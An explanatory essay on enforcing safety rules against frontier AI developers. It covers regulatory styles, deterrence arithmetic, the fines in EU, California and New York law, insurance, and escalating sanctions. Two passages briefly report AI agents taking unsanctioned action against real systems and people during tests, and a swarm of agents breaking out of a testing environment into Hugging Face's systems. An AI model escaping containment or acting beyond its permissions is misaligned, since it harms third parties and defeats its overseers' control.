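# Cooperative and adversarial regulation of frontier AI developers, and the role of deterrence

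## What cooperative and adversarial regulation mean

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Several governments now write rules for them, and officials must decide how to enforce those rules. Officials can advise a company's engineers and agree with them on a fix, which scholars call cooperative regulation. They can also look for violations and bring a case, which scholars call adversarial regulation. Scholars have debated the two styles for decades, mostly in relation to factories, rivers and nursing homes. For frontier AI, the main question is whether a regulator can agree on engineering standards with developers, enforce them without constant legal conflict, and still deter unsafe conduct. Deterring conduct means preventing it by making a company expect to lose more from it than it gains.

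### Two styles of enforcement

The sociologist Albert Reiss distinguished compliance systems from deterrence systems in *Policing of Organizational Life* (1983). Officials in a compliance system try to secure conformity with the law without defining, processing and penalizing violators. Officials in a deterrence system also want conformity, but they get it by detecting violations, finding those responsible and punishing them, so that fewer people offend in future. If an inspector in a compliance system finds a leaking valve and has it repaired that afternoon, the job is done, whereas an inspector in a deterrence system would treat the leak as evidence and continue until someone was punished. Reiss thought compliance enforcement appropriate where violations have serious consequences and the aim is to prevent them.

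Regulation is cooperative when officials seek compliance mainly through advice, negotiation and joint problem-solving, and adversarial when they seek it mainly by detecting violations and punishing them through formal legal proceedings. Most agencies do some of both. *The AI Regulatory Pyramid* (Lobel, 2025) describes the range between collaborative and adversarial regulation of AI as neither binary nor static.

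"Adversarial" has another meaning, which bears on the "constant legal conflict" that a regulator would like to avoid. The political scientist Robert Kagan uses the term *adversarial legalism* for the American habit of making policy, carrying it out and settling disputes through lawyer-dominated litigation. *American Adversarialism* (2004), a review essay on Kagan's book about the subject, describes its two features. The first is formal legal contestation, in which competing interests readily invoke rights, duties and procedures backed by penalties or judicial review. The second is litigant activism, in which the disputing parties and their lawyers, rather than judges or officials, assert the claims and gather the evidence. Kagan contrasts adversarial legalism with bureaucratic legalism, the more hierarchical style of continental Europe, where judges run the proceedings.

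An agency can therefore be strict without being adversarial in Kagan's sense, and companies or citizens can start the conflict instead. American companies sue to overturn rules, permits and penalties, and many American statutes let private citizens sue companies because legislators did not trust officials to do it. In The Regulatory Review's interview *Regulation in a Litigious State*, Kagan said that litigation should play as small a part in regulation as possible because it is costly, slow and often infuriating. But he called it essential when a company violates rules persistently or seriously, or when an agency issues a rule that lacks a basis in evidence and would do more harm than good. He thinks the threat of a lawsuit makes officials more rigid but also more attentive to their statute's purpose.

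The burden of this litigation is in dispute. *American Adversarialism* accepts the concept but finds Kagan's evidence thin, both for a marked increase since the 1960s and for the claim that the harms outweigh the benefits. Trials ended 11.5 percent of federal civil cases in 1962 and only 1.8 percent in 2001. Federal appeals rose from 3,899 in 1960 to 57,464 in 2001, but a study of 1977 to 1993 traced much of the growth to the larger number of cases in the lower courts, and found substantial rises in the rate of appeal only among prisoners. These figures don't isolate disputes between companies and regulators, but they give reason to doubt that a regulator with real penalties must be constantly in court.

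### Three separate choices

Discussions of "cooperative" regulation often conflate three separate decisions that a government makes, none of which settles the others. The government decides whether to impose the content of a rule or negotiate it with the firms, whether officials police the rule by advice or by punishment, and whether any sanction exists for a firm that refuses to comply.

English water pollution control in the 1970s and early 1980s shows how far enforcement can differ from the written law. Keith Hawkins, a British scholar of law and society, accompanied field officers on their rounds and wrote a book about them, which Reiss (1985) reviewed in *Compliance Without Coercion*. An Act of 1951 prohibited discharges into rivers without official consent. Liability was strict, so a polluter was guilty even without intent, and it extended to individuals as well as companies. The written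 rule was imposed and harsh, but in practice the regional water authorities negotiated each consent separately, with limits that suited the site. Their officers tolerated pollution that was bearable and did not attract public attention, and they seldom went to court. When a polluter resisted, they exaggerated both the likelihood and the size of a penalty, because the real penalties were light and the legal process was slow.

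Regulators can also negotiate a rule and then punish violations of it severely. In 2012 the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, settled a privacy case against Facebook with a consent order, a legally binding settlement whose terms the agency and the company negotiate. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had broken those terms. By contrast, the officers who enforced Parliament's outright ban on river pollution relied on bargaining and bluff and rarely prosecuted anyone. Reiss nonetheless judged the system they had built reasonably effective.

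However, a severe penalty does not make up for a badly chosen rule. Georgetown Law (2026) argues that enforcement against technology companies typically produces consent decrees that put compliance bureaucracy ahead of real change, so companies commission expensive audits, leave the causes of harm in place, and treat the whole process as a manageable cost. If that is right, enforcement is weak as much because of the terms agencies seek in negotiations as because of the size of the fines.

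The political scientist John Scholz (1997), in *Enforcement Policy and Corporate Misconduct*, holds that the largest penalty an agency can credibly threaten determines its bargaining power, even with firms that cooperate. Early proposals for AI likewise backed negotiated standards with sanctions. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper whose contributors included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, proposed that companies, officials and outside groups develop safety standards together. It also called self-regulation unlikely to suffice, and considered a supervisory authority that could punish noncompliance, or a licence that developers would need before releasing a model.

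### Why firms break rules

Whether advice or punishment works depends a good deal on why the firm broke the rule. In the late 1970s Kagan and Scholz interviewed American inspectors and the managers they inspected, in industries from steel foundries to dairies, and found that people thought of offending firms in three ways.

The calculating firm, or "amoral calculator", breaks a rule when it expects to profit from doing so. Advice won't change its behavior, so the fitting response is deterrence, which means raising the chance of detection and setting a penalty large enough to make breaking the rule unprofitable.

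Another kind of firm is a "political citizen" that ordinarily obeys the law but considers a particular rule unreasonable. Kagan and Scholz recommend that officials negotiate with such a firm, explaining the rule or changing it if the firm is right. Firms' objections are sometimes correct. In 1978 a federal court struck down an American braking standard for trucks because the evidence showed that the required systems were unreliable and might even have caused accidents. Punishing every truck maker that resisted the standard would have meant enforcing a potentially dangerous rule.

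An incompetent firm means to comply but fails. A supervisor forgets to pass on an instruction, for example, or a temporary employee opens the wrong valve. The river officers Hawkins studied saw this constantly, and Reiss observes that the person the law held responsible was almost never the one whose act caused the spill. The remedy for such firms is education, with the inspector acting as a kind of consultant.

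Kagan and Scholz warned that an agency which believes in only one of these explanations for violations will do harm whenever the cause is a different one. Heavy fines turn a reasonable objector into an opponent, for example, and patient advice gives a calculating firm more time to profit. Their evidence was exploratory, and they acknowledged that their sample of agencies and companies was not systematic. Still, they observed that three oil refineries in one California county had sharply different violation rates, even though inspectors visited all three almost daily. Since surveillance was equally intense, something inside the companies must have accounted for much of the difference.

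The types are hard to tell apart. A company that broke a rule for money may persuade itself afterwards that the rule was silly, and will then argue like a principled objector. Firms also change. A California enforcement official told the researchers that his inspectors treated every visit to a nursing home as a potential prosecution, because a change of staff could turn a good home into a bad one within a couple of weeks.

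Critics suspected that the kinder pictures of companies served as an excuse. Pearce and Tombs (1990), in *Ideology, Hegemony, and Empiricism*, attacked the view that companies are mostly well-meaning bunglers who need advice, and that their lawbreaking therefore calls for different treatment from other lawbreaking. Hawkins (1990), in *Compliance Strategy, Prosecution Policy, and Aunt Sally*, replied that agencies with scarce resources have to be selective because corporations commit vast numbers of violations, many of them minor in most people's eyes. This is a good answer for an agency that oversees thousands of farms and workshops, but a weaker one for a frontier AI regulator, which has only a handful of companies to watch and for which a single violation could be grave.

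### What is unusual about frontier developers

The small number of developers also changes the relationship. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, note that a few developers, mostly in the United States and China, make the most consequential decisions about these models, while the risks are worldwide. A regulator in one of those two countries can get to know every company it supervises and will deal with each of them repeatedly. According to Scholz, cooperation can hold under these conditions if each side values the gains from future dealings above what it could get by cheating now. But the English officers' bluff depended on polluters not knowing how light the penalties were, so it would work poorly on large companies whose lawyers can look the penalties up.

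These companies also know more than their regulators. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument from Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, that global coordination cannot be effective while private firms hold the data about what models can do. The knowledge gap makes it especially hard to remedy incompetence by teaching. Few officials could teach a frontier laboratory how to train a model safely, the way a food inspector can teach a small dairy about hygiene.

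Yet the developers' own knowledge has gaps. Anderljung and colleagues warned in 2023 that dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly and go unnoticed. By July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and two frontier developers had published accounts of AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests. Scholz argues that a less expert outsider may still be useful because every system for detecting errors sometimes fails, and an agency, an insurer and a company tend to miss different things, so several overlapping checks catch more errors than one good check. He adds that knowledge about the harms of a new product tends to be scarce because everyone benefits from that knowledge, but no single company has enough reason to pay for it.

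Pressure to release quickly makes this worse, because a developer that delays a release for another month of testing bears the whole cost of the delay and may lose customers to a rival that skips the tests. Firestone, the American tire maker, faced similar pressure in the 1970s. It did not run its full range of tests on a new line of radial tires, apparently in part because its sales staff wanted to start selling them before foreign competitors took more of the market. A company under this pressure can be both a calculator and a political citizen, in that it would accept the test if its rivals had to run it too. A rule that binds all of them reduces the temptation to skip tests and can help cautious people inside a company. Corporate safety managers told Kagan and Scholz that supervisors cooperated more readily when the managers could say that the law required a measure.

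Some of the possible harms from frontier AI cannot be undone, and this most distinguishes it from what inspectors ordinarily deal with. Scholz puts reversibility first among his criteria for judging how a legal system handles corporate error, because a court can make good a loss of money but not a death or permanent damage to the environment. Anderljung and colleagues had in mind models that help a non-expert build a biological weapon or that evade human control, and pointed out that a model's capabilities can spread rapidly once it is out, beyond the reach of its developer's safeguards. A fine cannot repair such harm, so it works only if the company feared it beforehand. An incompetent company does not know that it is about to break a rule, so there is no particular moment when fear of a fine would stop it. This is a reason for early contact between regulators and engineers, and equally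 for a power to act before harm occurs, as the American drug regulator does when it requires approval before a company may sell a medicine.

### The instruments in place

The main instruments that now apply to frontier developers combine these choices in different ways. The European Union has a statute, the AI Act, and a voluntary Code of Practice that developers can follow to show that they meet the Act's duties on general-purpose models. In the United States, state laws include Illinois's SB 315 as well as the California and New York laws in the table. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that President Trump and the heads of six technology companies had signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

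| Instrument | Does it bind? | When it takes effect | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Yes | Duties since August 2, 2025; enforcement powers since August 2, 2026 | European Commission, through its AI Office |
| EU Code of Practice | No; developers choose whether to sign | Published July 10, 2025 | Nobody directly; the AI Office considers it when it enforces the Act |
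| California SB 53 | Yes | January 1, 2026 | California Attorney General |
| New York RAISE Act | Yes | January 1, 2027 | New York Attorney General |
| White House Accord | No | Signed September 29, 2026 | No legal enforcer |

Binding duties are rare in jurisdictions that host no frontier developer. Schwab and colleagues reviewed what twenty of these jurisdictions, counting the EU as one, had enacted or proposed on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. Sixteen address at least three of the four areas, but only 22 percent of the provisions are in binding law. Prohibitions cover how people use an AI system nearly four times as often as what the system can do, so enforcement has to wait for harm. Almost every body that evaluates models lacks the power to act on its findings, though the European AI Office has that power under the AI Act. None of the jurisdictions outside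 the EU legally requires developers to evaluate their models.

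## How penalties deter, and when they do not

The economist Gary Becker modeled deterrence mathematically in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), and later scholars used his model to work out how large a fine must be to deter a violation. By that standard, the fines American states have set for frontier developers are far too small to deter a violation worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

### The expected penalty

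Suppose a company would gain an amount G by breaking a rule. The authorities detect and punish such violations with probability p, and the fine is F. The company keeps G in every case but pays F in only some of them, so its average profit from the violation is G − p × F. If it cares only about that average, it will obey when

p × F > G.

The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. A $10 million fine that a company has a one-in-ten chance of paying is an expected penalty of $1 million, so it won't stop a violation worth $2 million. To deter a violation, the fine must exceed the gain from it divided by the chance of punishment, so the minimum fine doubles whenever that chance halves.

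This condition gives the smallest fine that will stop a violation. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell, in *The Economic Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* (2000), instead based the fine on the harm. If every violator paid, a fine equal to the harm, H, would make the company bear the full cost of its violation. If only a fraction p of violators pay, the fine has to be H/p to keep the expected fine at H. For example, if a violation does $200 million of damage and is punished one time in four, the fine has to be $800 million.

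A company facing a fine of H/p, the harm divided by the probability of being penalized, will still break the rule if its gain exceeds the harm. Economists accept this because a badly drafted rule should not block a product whose benefits outweigh the damage. But the harm from a catastrophic accident would be so large that no company could pay H/p. A legislature that wants to prevent such an accident has to base the penalty on the company's gain instead, and set it high enough that skipping a precaution is never profitable.

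Doubling either the probability or the severity of a penalty doubles the expected penalty. Inspectors cost money and a higher fine costs almost nothing to enact, so a government could in theory dismiss most of its inspectors and impose enormous fines on the few violators it caught. Polinsky and Shavell argued against going that far because violators have limited wealth, and because people who dislike risk suffer more from a rare, ruinous penalty than from a frequent, moderate one. Also, if a minor violation already carries the maximum fine, a company that has committed one has no further reason to avoid a grave one.

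### What the fines could deter

Suppose a developer with an annual turnover of $50 billion would gain $500 million by releasing a model one month early, before finishing required safety tests. The gain is about an eighth of one month's turnover.

The largest fine this company could face would come from the European Commission, which can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). For this company, the maximum is $1.5 billion. The fine deters if p × $1.5 billion exceeds $500 million, where p is the company's estimate of its chance of paying the maximum, so p must be more than one in three.

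American fines are fixed sums. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's analysis, puts California's maximum at $1 million per violation, whether or not the company has offended before. New York's legislature set $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, then cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect. Public.Law's copy of the statute, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* (2026), confirms the lower amounts. The New York State Senate's bill text adds a penalty of $1,000 a day for a large developer that fails to file a required disclosure statement.

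Two bills would impose daily fines. New York state legislators introduced the RAISE Act 2.0 at the end of October 2026, with fines of up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. In Congress, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner proposed fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

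| Law or bill | Status in late 2026 | Maximum fine | Most that one 30-day violation could cost the example company |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Fining powers in effect | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1.5 billion |
| California SB 53 | In effect | $1 million per violation | $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $3 million |
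| New York RAISE Act 2.0 | Bill | $1 million a day, then $3 million a day | $90 million |
| Schatz–Warner bill | Bill | $250,000 per violation per day | $7.5 million |

None of the American fines could deter this early release, even if punishment were certain. A $1 million fine would offset at most $1 million of the gain, and the $90 million that a repeat violation could cost under the RAISE Act 2.0 is less than a fifth of the gain. Fines of $3 million a day would take 167 days to match it, so they would put pressure on a company that left a violation uncorrected for half a year, but not on one that released early and finished its tests a month later. Prosecutors could raise the total by counting many violations in one episode, but in California they would need 500 to match the gain.

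These fines are also small for every company they cover. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that both states define a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for any of them.

A small fine can be enough to deter a violation that saves the company little. New York's fines apply when a large developer fails to publish or send a required document, makes a forbidden false statement, fails to report an incident or doesn't follow its own safety framework. A company saves little by withholding a document, and anyone can see that it is missing. Skipping a promised test inside the laboratory could save far more and leave no public trace. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes duties that outsiders can easily verify, such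 as submitting a model for review, from internal practices that come to light only through whistleblowers, audits or investigations. Under the H/p rule, which sets the fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, the hidden violation should carry the larger fine, but New York has the same maximum for both.

Nobody can yet calculate how likely a frontier developer is to be punished. New York's statute does not let private citizens sue over violations, so enforcement depends on the state. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026. But when the state opened its registration portal, a spokesperson declined to say how it would act against companies that failed to register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*. In Europe, Mills reports, the Commission sent information requests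 to more than 30 AI companies on September 1, 2026, a month after its powers took effect. The requests make detection more likely, and a company that refuses to answer risks a fine for that alone.

Delay also weakens a fine. If the example company expected to pay the European maximum five years after the violation, and discounted future money at 10 percent a year, the $1.5 billion fine would be worth about $930 million to it on the day of release. To deter the company, the chance of punishment would then have to exceed 54 percent, instead of one in three.

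### Certainty against severity

Curl and Rozenshtein argue that the certainty of being caught and punished matters far more than the severity of the punishment, so governments may gain more from better monitoring than from higher fines. They cite a 2013 review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, which deals mostly with policing and prison sentences. Companies with legal departments might respond differently from individual offenders, so studies of companies are a better guide.

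The broadest of these is *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (2014), a systematic review by Sally Simpson and colleagues for the Campbell Collaboration, a network that pools research on social policy. It covers studies of laws, punitive sanctions, inspections and other regulatory actions. Single measures had inconsistent effects, and the effects of new laws and of punishment alone were generally weak. Combinations of measures showed the clearest deterrent effect. However, the studies defined corporate crime in different ways and few were experiments, so the review is better evidence against relying on a single measure than for any particular combination.

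A study in California had a stronger design because the state's workplace safety agency chose some businesses in hazardous industries for inspection at random. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson compared 409 of the inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Injury rates fell by 9.4 percent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and the cost of injuries fell by 26 percent. The researchers found no sign of harm to employment, sales or the firms' survival. Since the agency chose at random, the inspections themselves probably caused the fall in injuries. But an inspector points out hazards, may impose a fine, and reminds managers that the agency exists, and the study does not show how much each contributed.

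Fines seem to affect companies other than the one that pays. Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward, in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (2005), studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, the violation rate across the state fell by about two-thirds. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect. Shimshack and Ward concluded that managers see how regulators treat other mills and revise their estimate of their own risk of being fined. Regulators did not assign the fines at random, so this evidence is weaker than that from the Californian experiment. The two-thirds drop was also from a violation rate that was already low.

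Publicity can also deter violations. From 2009 the federal workplace safety agency, OSHA, issued press releases about violations when the penalty exceeded a threshold, usually $40,000. Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) compared cases just above the threshold with similar cases just below it, which the agency was less likely to publicize. After a press release, other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometers had 73 percent fewer violations. Johnson estimated that the agency would have needed 210 extra inspections to achieve the same improvement.

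These results support the view that modest penalties work when enforcement is regular and visible. None of the studies compared a large fine with a small one at the same odds of detection, so they don't show that severity is unimportant. They also concern duties such as putting guards on machines or treating wastewater, where a company probably gains far less from a single violation than an AI developer could earn by releasing a model early.

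Whether it is better to raise the chance of punishment or the size of the fine therefore depends on how large the maximum fine already is. With a $1 million maximum, raising the chance of punishment from 10 percent to 100 percent adds only $900,000 to the expected penalty, too little to deter a company that stands to gain $500 million. With the European maximum, raising the chance from 10 to 40 percent increases the expected penalty from $150 million to $600 million and makes the violation unprofitable. Curl and Rozenshtein's advice to invest in detection suits the European Commission, but the American states would first need fines that exceed what a company gains from the violation.

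The first major fine could have a large effect on other firms in an industry with so few companies, because every developer's lawyers would study it. But they would also learn how much the regulator was willing to ask for, and a small first penalty could lower their estimate of the risk.

### Why companies often comply anyway

Many companies obey rules that the formula predicts they will break. The economist Winston Harrington described this puzzle in American pollution control in *Enforcement Leverage When Penalties Are Restricted* (1988). Regulators inspected most plants rarely and seldom fined the violators they found, yet most plants appeared to comply most of the time. Other scholars named this the Harrington paradox.

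Harrington's own explanation was that companies look beyond the immediate fine. In his model, the regulator keeps a list of past violators, whom it inspects more often and fines more heavily. A company with a clean record may obey even if compliance costs more than today's expected fine, because a violation would also put it on the list. This threat works best if the company values its future dealings with the regulator, as developers that plan to release many models presumably do.

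Other explanations rely on what managers believe or fear. They may overestimate the legal risk, as the English polluters did when river officers exaggerated the penalties. Some think they ought to obey the law. Equipment performance also varies from day to day, so managers who want to avoid an accidental violation have to aim well below the legal limit, and their plant will then appear more obedient than the fine alone would make it.

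Fear of a damaged reputation may also deter companies, but it may not help much where the victims are strangers. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly, in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005), found that companies lost market value when news of environmental violations broke, but that the loss was about the size of the legal penalties. Investors didn't seem to expect customers to leave. The employers Johnson studied had more to fear from bad publicity, because the people at risk were their own workers. An AI developer might likewise lose paying customers if its model misleads them, but might not if its model helps somebody attack a third party.

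The paradox may also be partly an illusion. In *Firms' Compliance to Environmental Regulation* (2006), Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle examined Norwegian enforcement records that at first seemed to confirm it, since inspections were infrequent and fines rare. When they separated minor from serious violations, the records roughly matched what Becker's formula predicts. Firms committed many minor violations, for which they had little to fear, and fewer serious ones, for which they faced a credible threat of harsh punishment.

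If Nyborg and Telle are right, good compliance with an easy duty does little to predict how a company will treat a burdensome one. Even if all the large developers registered in New York and published their frameworks on time, this would be weak evidence that any of them would delay a valuable release because its framework required another month of tests.

### Where larger fines stop working

Raising the maximum fine has limited effect because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it could not pay for the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer has $30 billion in assets and each year runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of an accident that would do $300 billion of damage. The expected harm is $300 million a year, but the company can lose only its $30 billion, so its own expected loss is $30 million a year. It therefore has reason to spend only about a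 tenth of what the danger would justify on safety. The prospect of a government rescue would reduce its expected loss further.

Fines can also fail to deter a solvent company if violations are hard enough to detect. The law professor John Coffee made this argument in *"No Soul to Damn: No Body to Kick"* (1981) and called the problem the deterrence trap. As the chance of punishment falls, the fine needed to deter a violation rises until the company cannot pay it, even if the violation did no great harm. In the example above, a 10 percent chance of punishment requires a fine of more than $5 billion, and a 1 percent chance requires more than $50 billion, which is the company's entire annual turnover.

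Coffee added that much of the burden of a huge fine falls on people who had no part in the violation, such as employees who lose their jobs and customers who pay higher prices. Judges and officials who foresee this may hesitate to impose such a fine, which lowers the probability of punishment and weakens the threat. He proposed an "equity fine", in which the company hands over newly issued shares instead of cash. Existing shareholders bear the loss, and the company keeps the money it needs to operate.

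Governments can also punish individuals, who have more to lose than money. PYMNTS reports that the RAISE Act 2.0 would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, which would at least identify someone responsible for their accuracy. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, considers an international ban on frontier AI research that countries might enforce with prison sentences. He guesses that research effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. The estimate also combines the effects of prison, stigma and lost investment, so it does not show how much personal penalties alone would reduce research.

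A fine can even make a violation more acceptable. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini observed ten Israeli day-care centers where parents sometimes collected their children late. After four weeks, six of the centers introduced a small fine for being more than ten minutes late. Late arrivals rose to about twice their earlier rate and did not fall when the centers dropped the fine. The likely reason is that parents who had felt guilty about keeping a teacher waiting now saw the fine as payment for a service.

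Guilt restrains a calculating company less than it restrains a parent, so a fine has less guilt to displace, and a large enough fine would have kept the parents punctual too. At AI developers, a small fine is more likely to do harm by weakening the company's own safety managers. When they tell colleagues that the law requires a precaution, as the managers Kagan and Scholz interviewed did, they will be less persuasive if everyone knows that skipping it costs at most $1 million. An executive can then describe the violation as a purchase. No study has tested this among AI developers.

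Fines are also less effective against violations that nobody chose. According to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026), a swarm of AI agents broke out of an internal testing environment in July 2026 and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In such cases, a fine can influence the earlier decision about how much to spend on containment.

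Suppose a developer could spend $50 million a year to cut the chance of a breach from 10 percent to 4 percent. If regulators punished half of all breaches with the $1.5 billion European maximum, the spending would save the company 0.06 × 0.5 × $1.5 billion, or $45 million, in expected fines, which is slightly less than it cost. If regulators punished 60 percent of breaches, it would save $54 million and be worthwhile. Under a $1 million maximum, with every breach punished, it would save only $60,000. This assumes that managers know the risk of a breach and how much the spending would reduce it, which an incompetent company does not know. The Californian experiment suggests that inspection can help such a company.

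### Whether insurance can fill the gaps

Liability insurance could make a developer pay for the risk in advance. An insurer would lose its own money in an accident it covers, so it has reason to charge careless companies more. In the earlier example of the developer with $30 billion in assets, full cover for the $300 billion accident would cost at least $300 million a year, because that is the expected annual loss. The developer would then pay for the whole risk, instead of the tenth that bankruptcy law leaves it with, and could lower its premium by becoming safer.

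Insurance also creates moral hazard, meaning that a company that no longer bears its losses has less reason to avoid them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asks when insurers reduce harm despite this. Insurers can make the company pay part of each loss, adjust the premium to its conduct, monitor it, or refuse cover unless it follows a safety code. Insurance makes an industry safer overall only if these measures outweigh the carelessness it encourages.

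Trout sees the greatest potential for insurance in catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers, because the market does little to punish those. He sees several of the necessary conditions in frontier AI, including a race for market share, overconfident founders and safety research whose benefits spill over to rivals. But he doesn't expect suitable insurance to arise by itself. He proposes that governments require developers to insure against catastrophic risks, which ordinary policies typically exclude. He also proposes that governments encourage a single specialized insurer for the few major developers, ideally a mutual, which is owned by its customers. His mandate would bar pure captives, insurers owned by the one company they insure, because only the developer's own money would be at risk.

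A mutual insurer owned by the developers would give each one a financial reason to care about its rivals' safety, because an accident at one would cost them all. It might also help prevent accidents caused by incompetence, as its engineers could learn from incidents across the industry and insist on repairs. Yet the insurer would have to price accidents for which there is almost no record. Trout acknowledges that critics have documented insurers that charged too little to win customers, or that encouraged clients to comply superficially and hide information. A monopoly insurer would not be tempted to undercut competitors, though developers who owned it would still prefer low premiums and lenient conditions. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks, but the company did not fund the research.

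Insurance would do little about the other weaknesses of fines. It works through liability for harm, so it gives a company no reason to obey a rule whose violation hurts nobody, such as a duty to report a near miss. Many legal systems also bar companies from insuring against punitive fines, since a fine that somebody else pays would no longer punish the company. An insurer can be judgment-proof too. If an accident did more damage than the insurer's reserves could cover, the victims or the state would bear the rest, and neither the insurer nor the developer would have had a financial reason to prevent that part of the damage.

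## Cooperation backed by escalating sanctions

A frontier developer and its regulator deal with each other repeatedly, over one model after another, and each can respond to what the other did last time. The expected-penalty formula leaves this out because it treats each violation separately. John Scholz's *Cooperation, Deterrence, and the Ecology of Regulatory Enforcement* (1984) analyzes the consequences of these repeated dealings, and responsive regulation, the best-known theory of cooperative enforcement, builds on its result. The European Union's powers over general-purpose models follow much the same pattern, and the European Commission began to use them in August 2026.

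### The enforcement game

Scholz described enforcement as a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, but if both cheat, both end up worse off than if neither had. The firm can comply in good faith or evade the rule wherever it thinks it can. The agency can be flexible, for example by overlooking technical breaches that harm nobody, or enforce every rule to the letter. The table gives illustrative payoffs, with the firm's first and the agency's second.

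| | Agency is flexible | Agency enforces to the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Firm complies | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm evades | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firm and the agency deal with each other only once, the firm does better by evading, whatever the agency does. It gets 5 instead of 3 if the agency is flexible, and 1 instead of 0 if the agency is strict. The agency likewise does better by being strict. If the firm complies, the agency gets 5 instead of 3, because it collects penalties for technical breaches on top of the firm's good-faith effort. If the firm evades, it gets 1 instead of 0. So the firm evades, the agency is strict, and each gets 1, although each would have got 3 if the firm had complied and the agency had been flexible.

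If they expect to meet again, either side can play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other's previous move. A firm that evades once against such an agency gets 5 in that round. If it then returns to compliance, it gets 0 in the next round, when the agency retaliates, and cooperation resumes after that. A firm that complies throughout gets 3 in both rounds. Let w be the weight the firm puts on the next round relative to the present one. Complying is at least as good as cheating once if

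3 + 3w ≥ 5, or w ≥ 2/3.

The two-thirds is the gain from cheating, 2, divided by the loss when the other side retaliates, 3. A firm that evaded forever would get 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worse than complying once w exceeds one-half. Occasional cheating is therefore harder to deter than permanent evasion. Because the payoffs are symmetrical, the agency must also give the future a weight of two-thirds to resist being strict with a compliant firm. An agency head who will leave office next year, or whose minister wants a prominent case, may not give it that much weight.

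The threshold depends on the chosen payoffs, and the assumption that an agency gains by harassing a compliant firm is open to doubt. The game also assumes that each side sees what the other did. If the agency notices an evasion only with probability p, the firm complies only if w × p is at least two-thirds, where w is the weight it gives the next round relative to the present one. With a 70 percent chance of detection, w would have to be about 95 percent. If the chance of detection is below two-thirds, tit-for-tat cannot sustain cooperation even if the firm values the next round as much as the present one.

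Even a developer that releases models regularly may have reason to evade such an agency. Suppose it discounts the next round by only 10 percent, so that w is 0.9, but believes the model it is about to release has a 40 percent chance of giving it a decisive lead, after which no regulator could effectively punish it. The next round then matters only in the other 60 percent of cases, and w falls to 0.9 × 0.6, or 0.54. Complying is worth 3 + 0.54 × 3, or 4.62, and evading is worth 5. Any chance of a decisive lead above about 26 percent would push w below the two-thirds needed for compliance. A large enough gain from evading can also make evasion the better choice for a patient company. If evading were worth 9 in the first round, tit-for-tat would fail at any weight, since two rounds of compliance are worth 6 at most.

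A harsher response can restore cooperation. If retaliation leaves the firm with −3 instead of 0, evading is worth 5 − 3w, and the weight the firm must put on the next round to comply falls from two-thirds to one-third. The developer with a weight of 0.54 would then comply. If its immediate payoff from evading were 9 instead of 5, retaliation would have to leave it with worse than −8. But a developer that is certain it will escape the regulator's reach puts no weight on the next round, so no later sanction can influence it.

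### The enforcement pyramid

Ian Ayres, a law professor and economist, and John Braithwaite, a criminologist, took up Scholz's argument in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They proposed that a regulator begin with persuasion, escalate if the firm does not cooperate, and relax when it does. They drew these responses as an enforcement pyramid that narrows from persuasion at the base to the most severe sanction at the top, because officials should use the harsher responses less often.

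Their example has six levels. If a developer skipped a safety test it had promised to run, officials would first ask why, explain what the rule is for and agree on a date for the test. If the date passed without a test, they would send a warning letter recording the violation and telling the company what would follow. The next response would be a civil penalty, a fine that does not require a criminal conviction. A criminal penalty would follow, with the stigma of a conviction and, in some legal systems, prison for managers. The agency would then suspend the company's license until it corrected the fault. At the top level, it would revoke the license and end the business.

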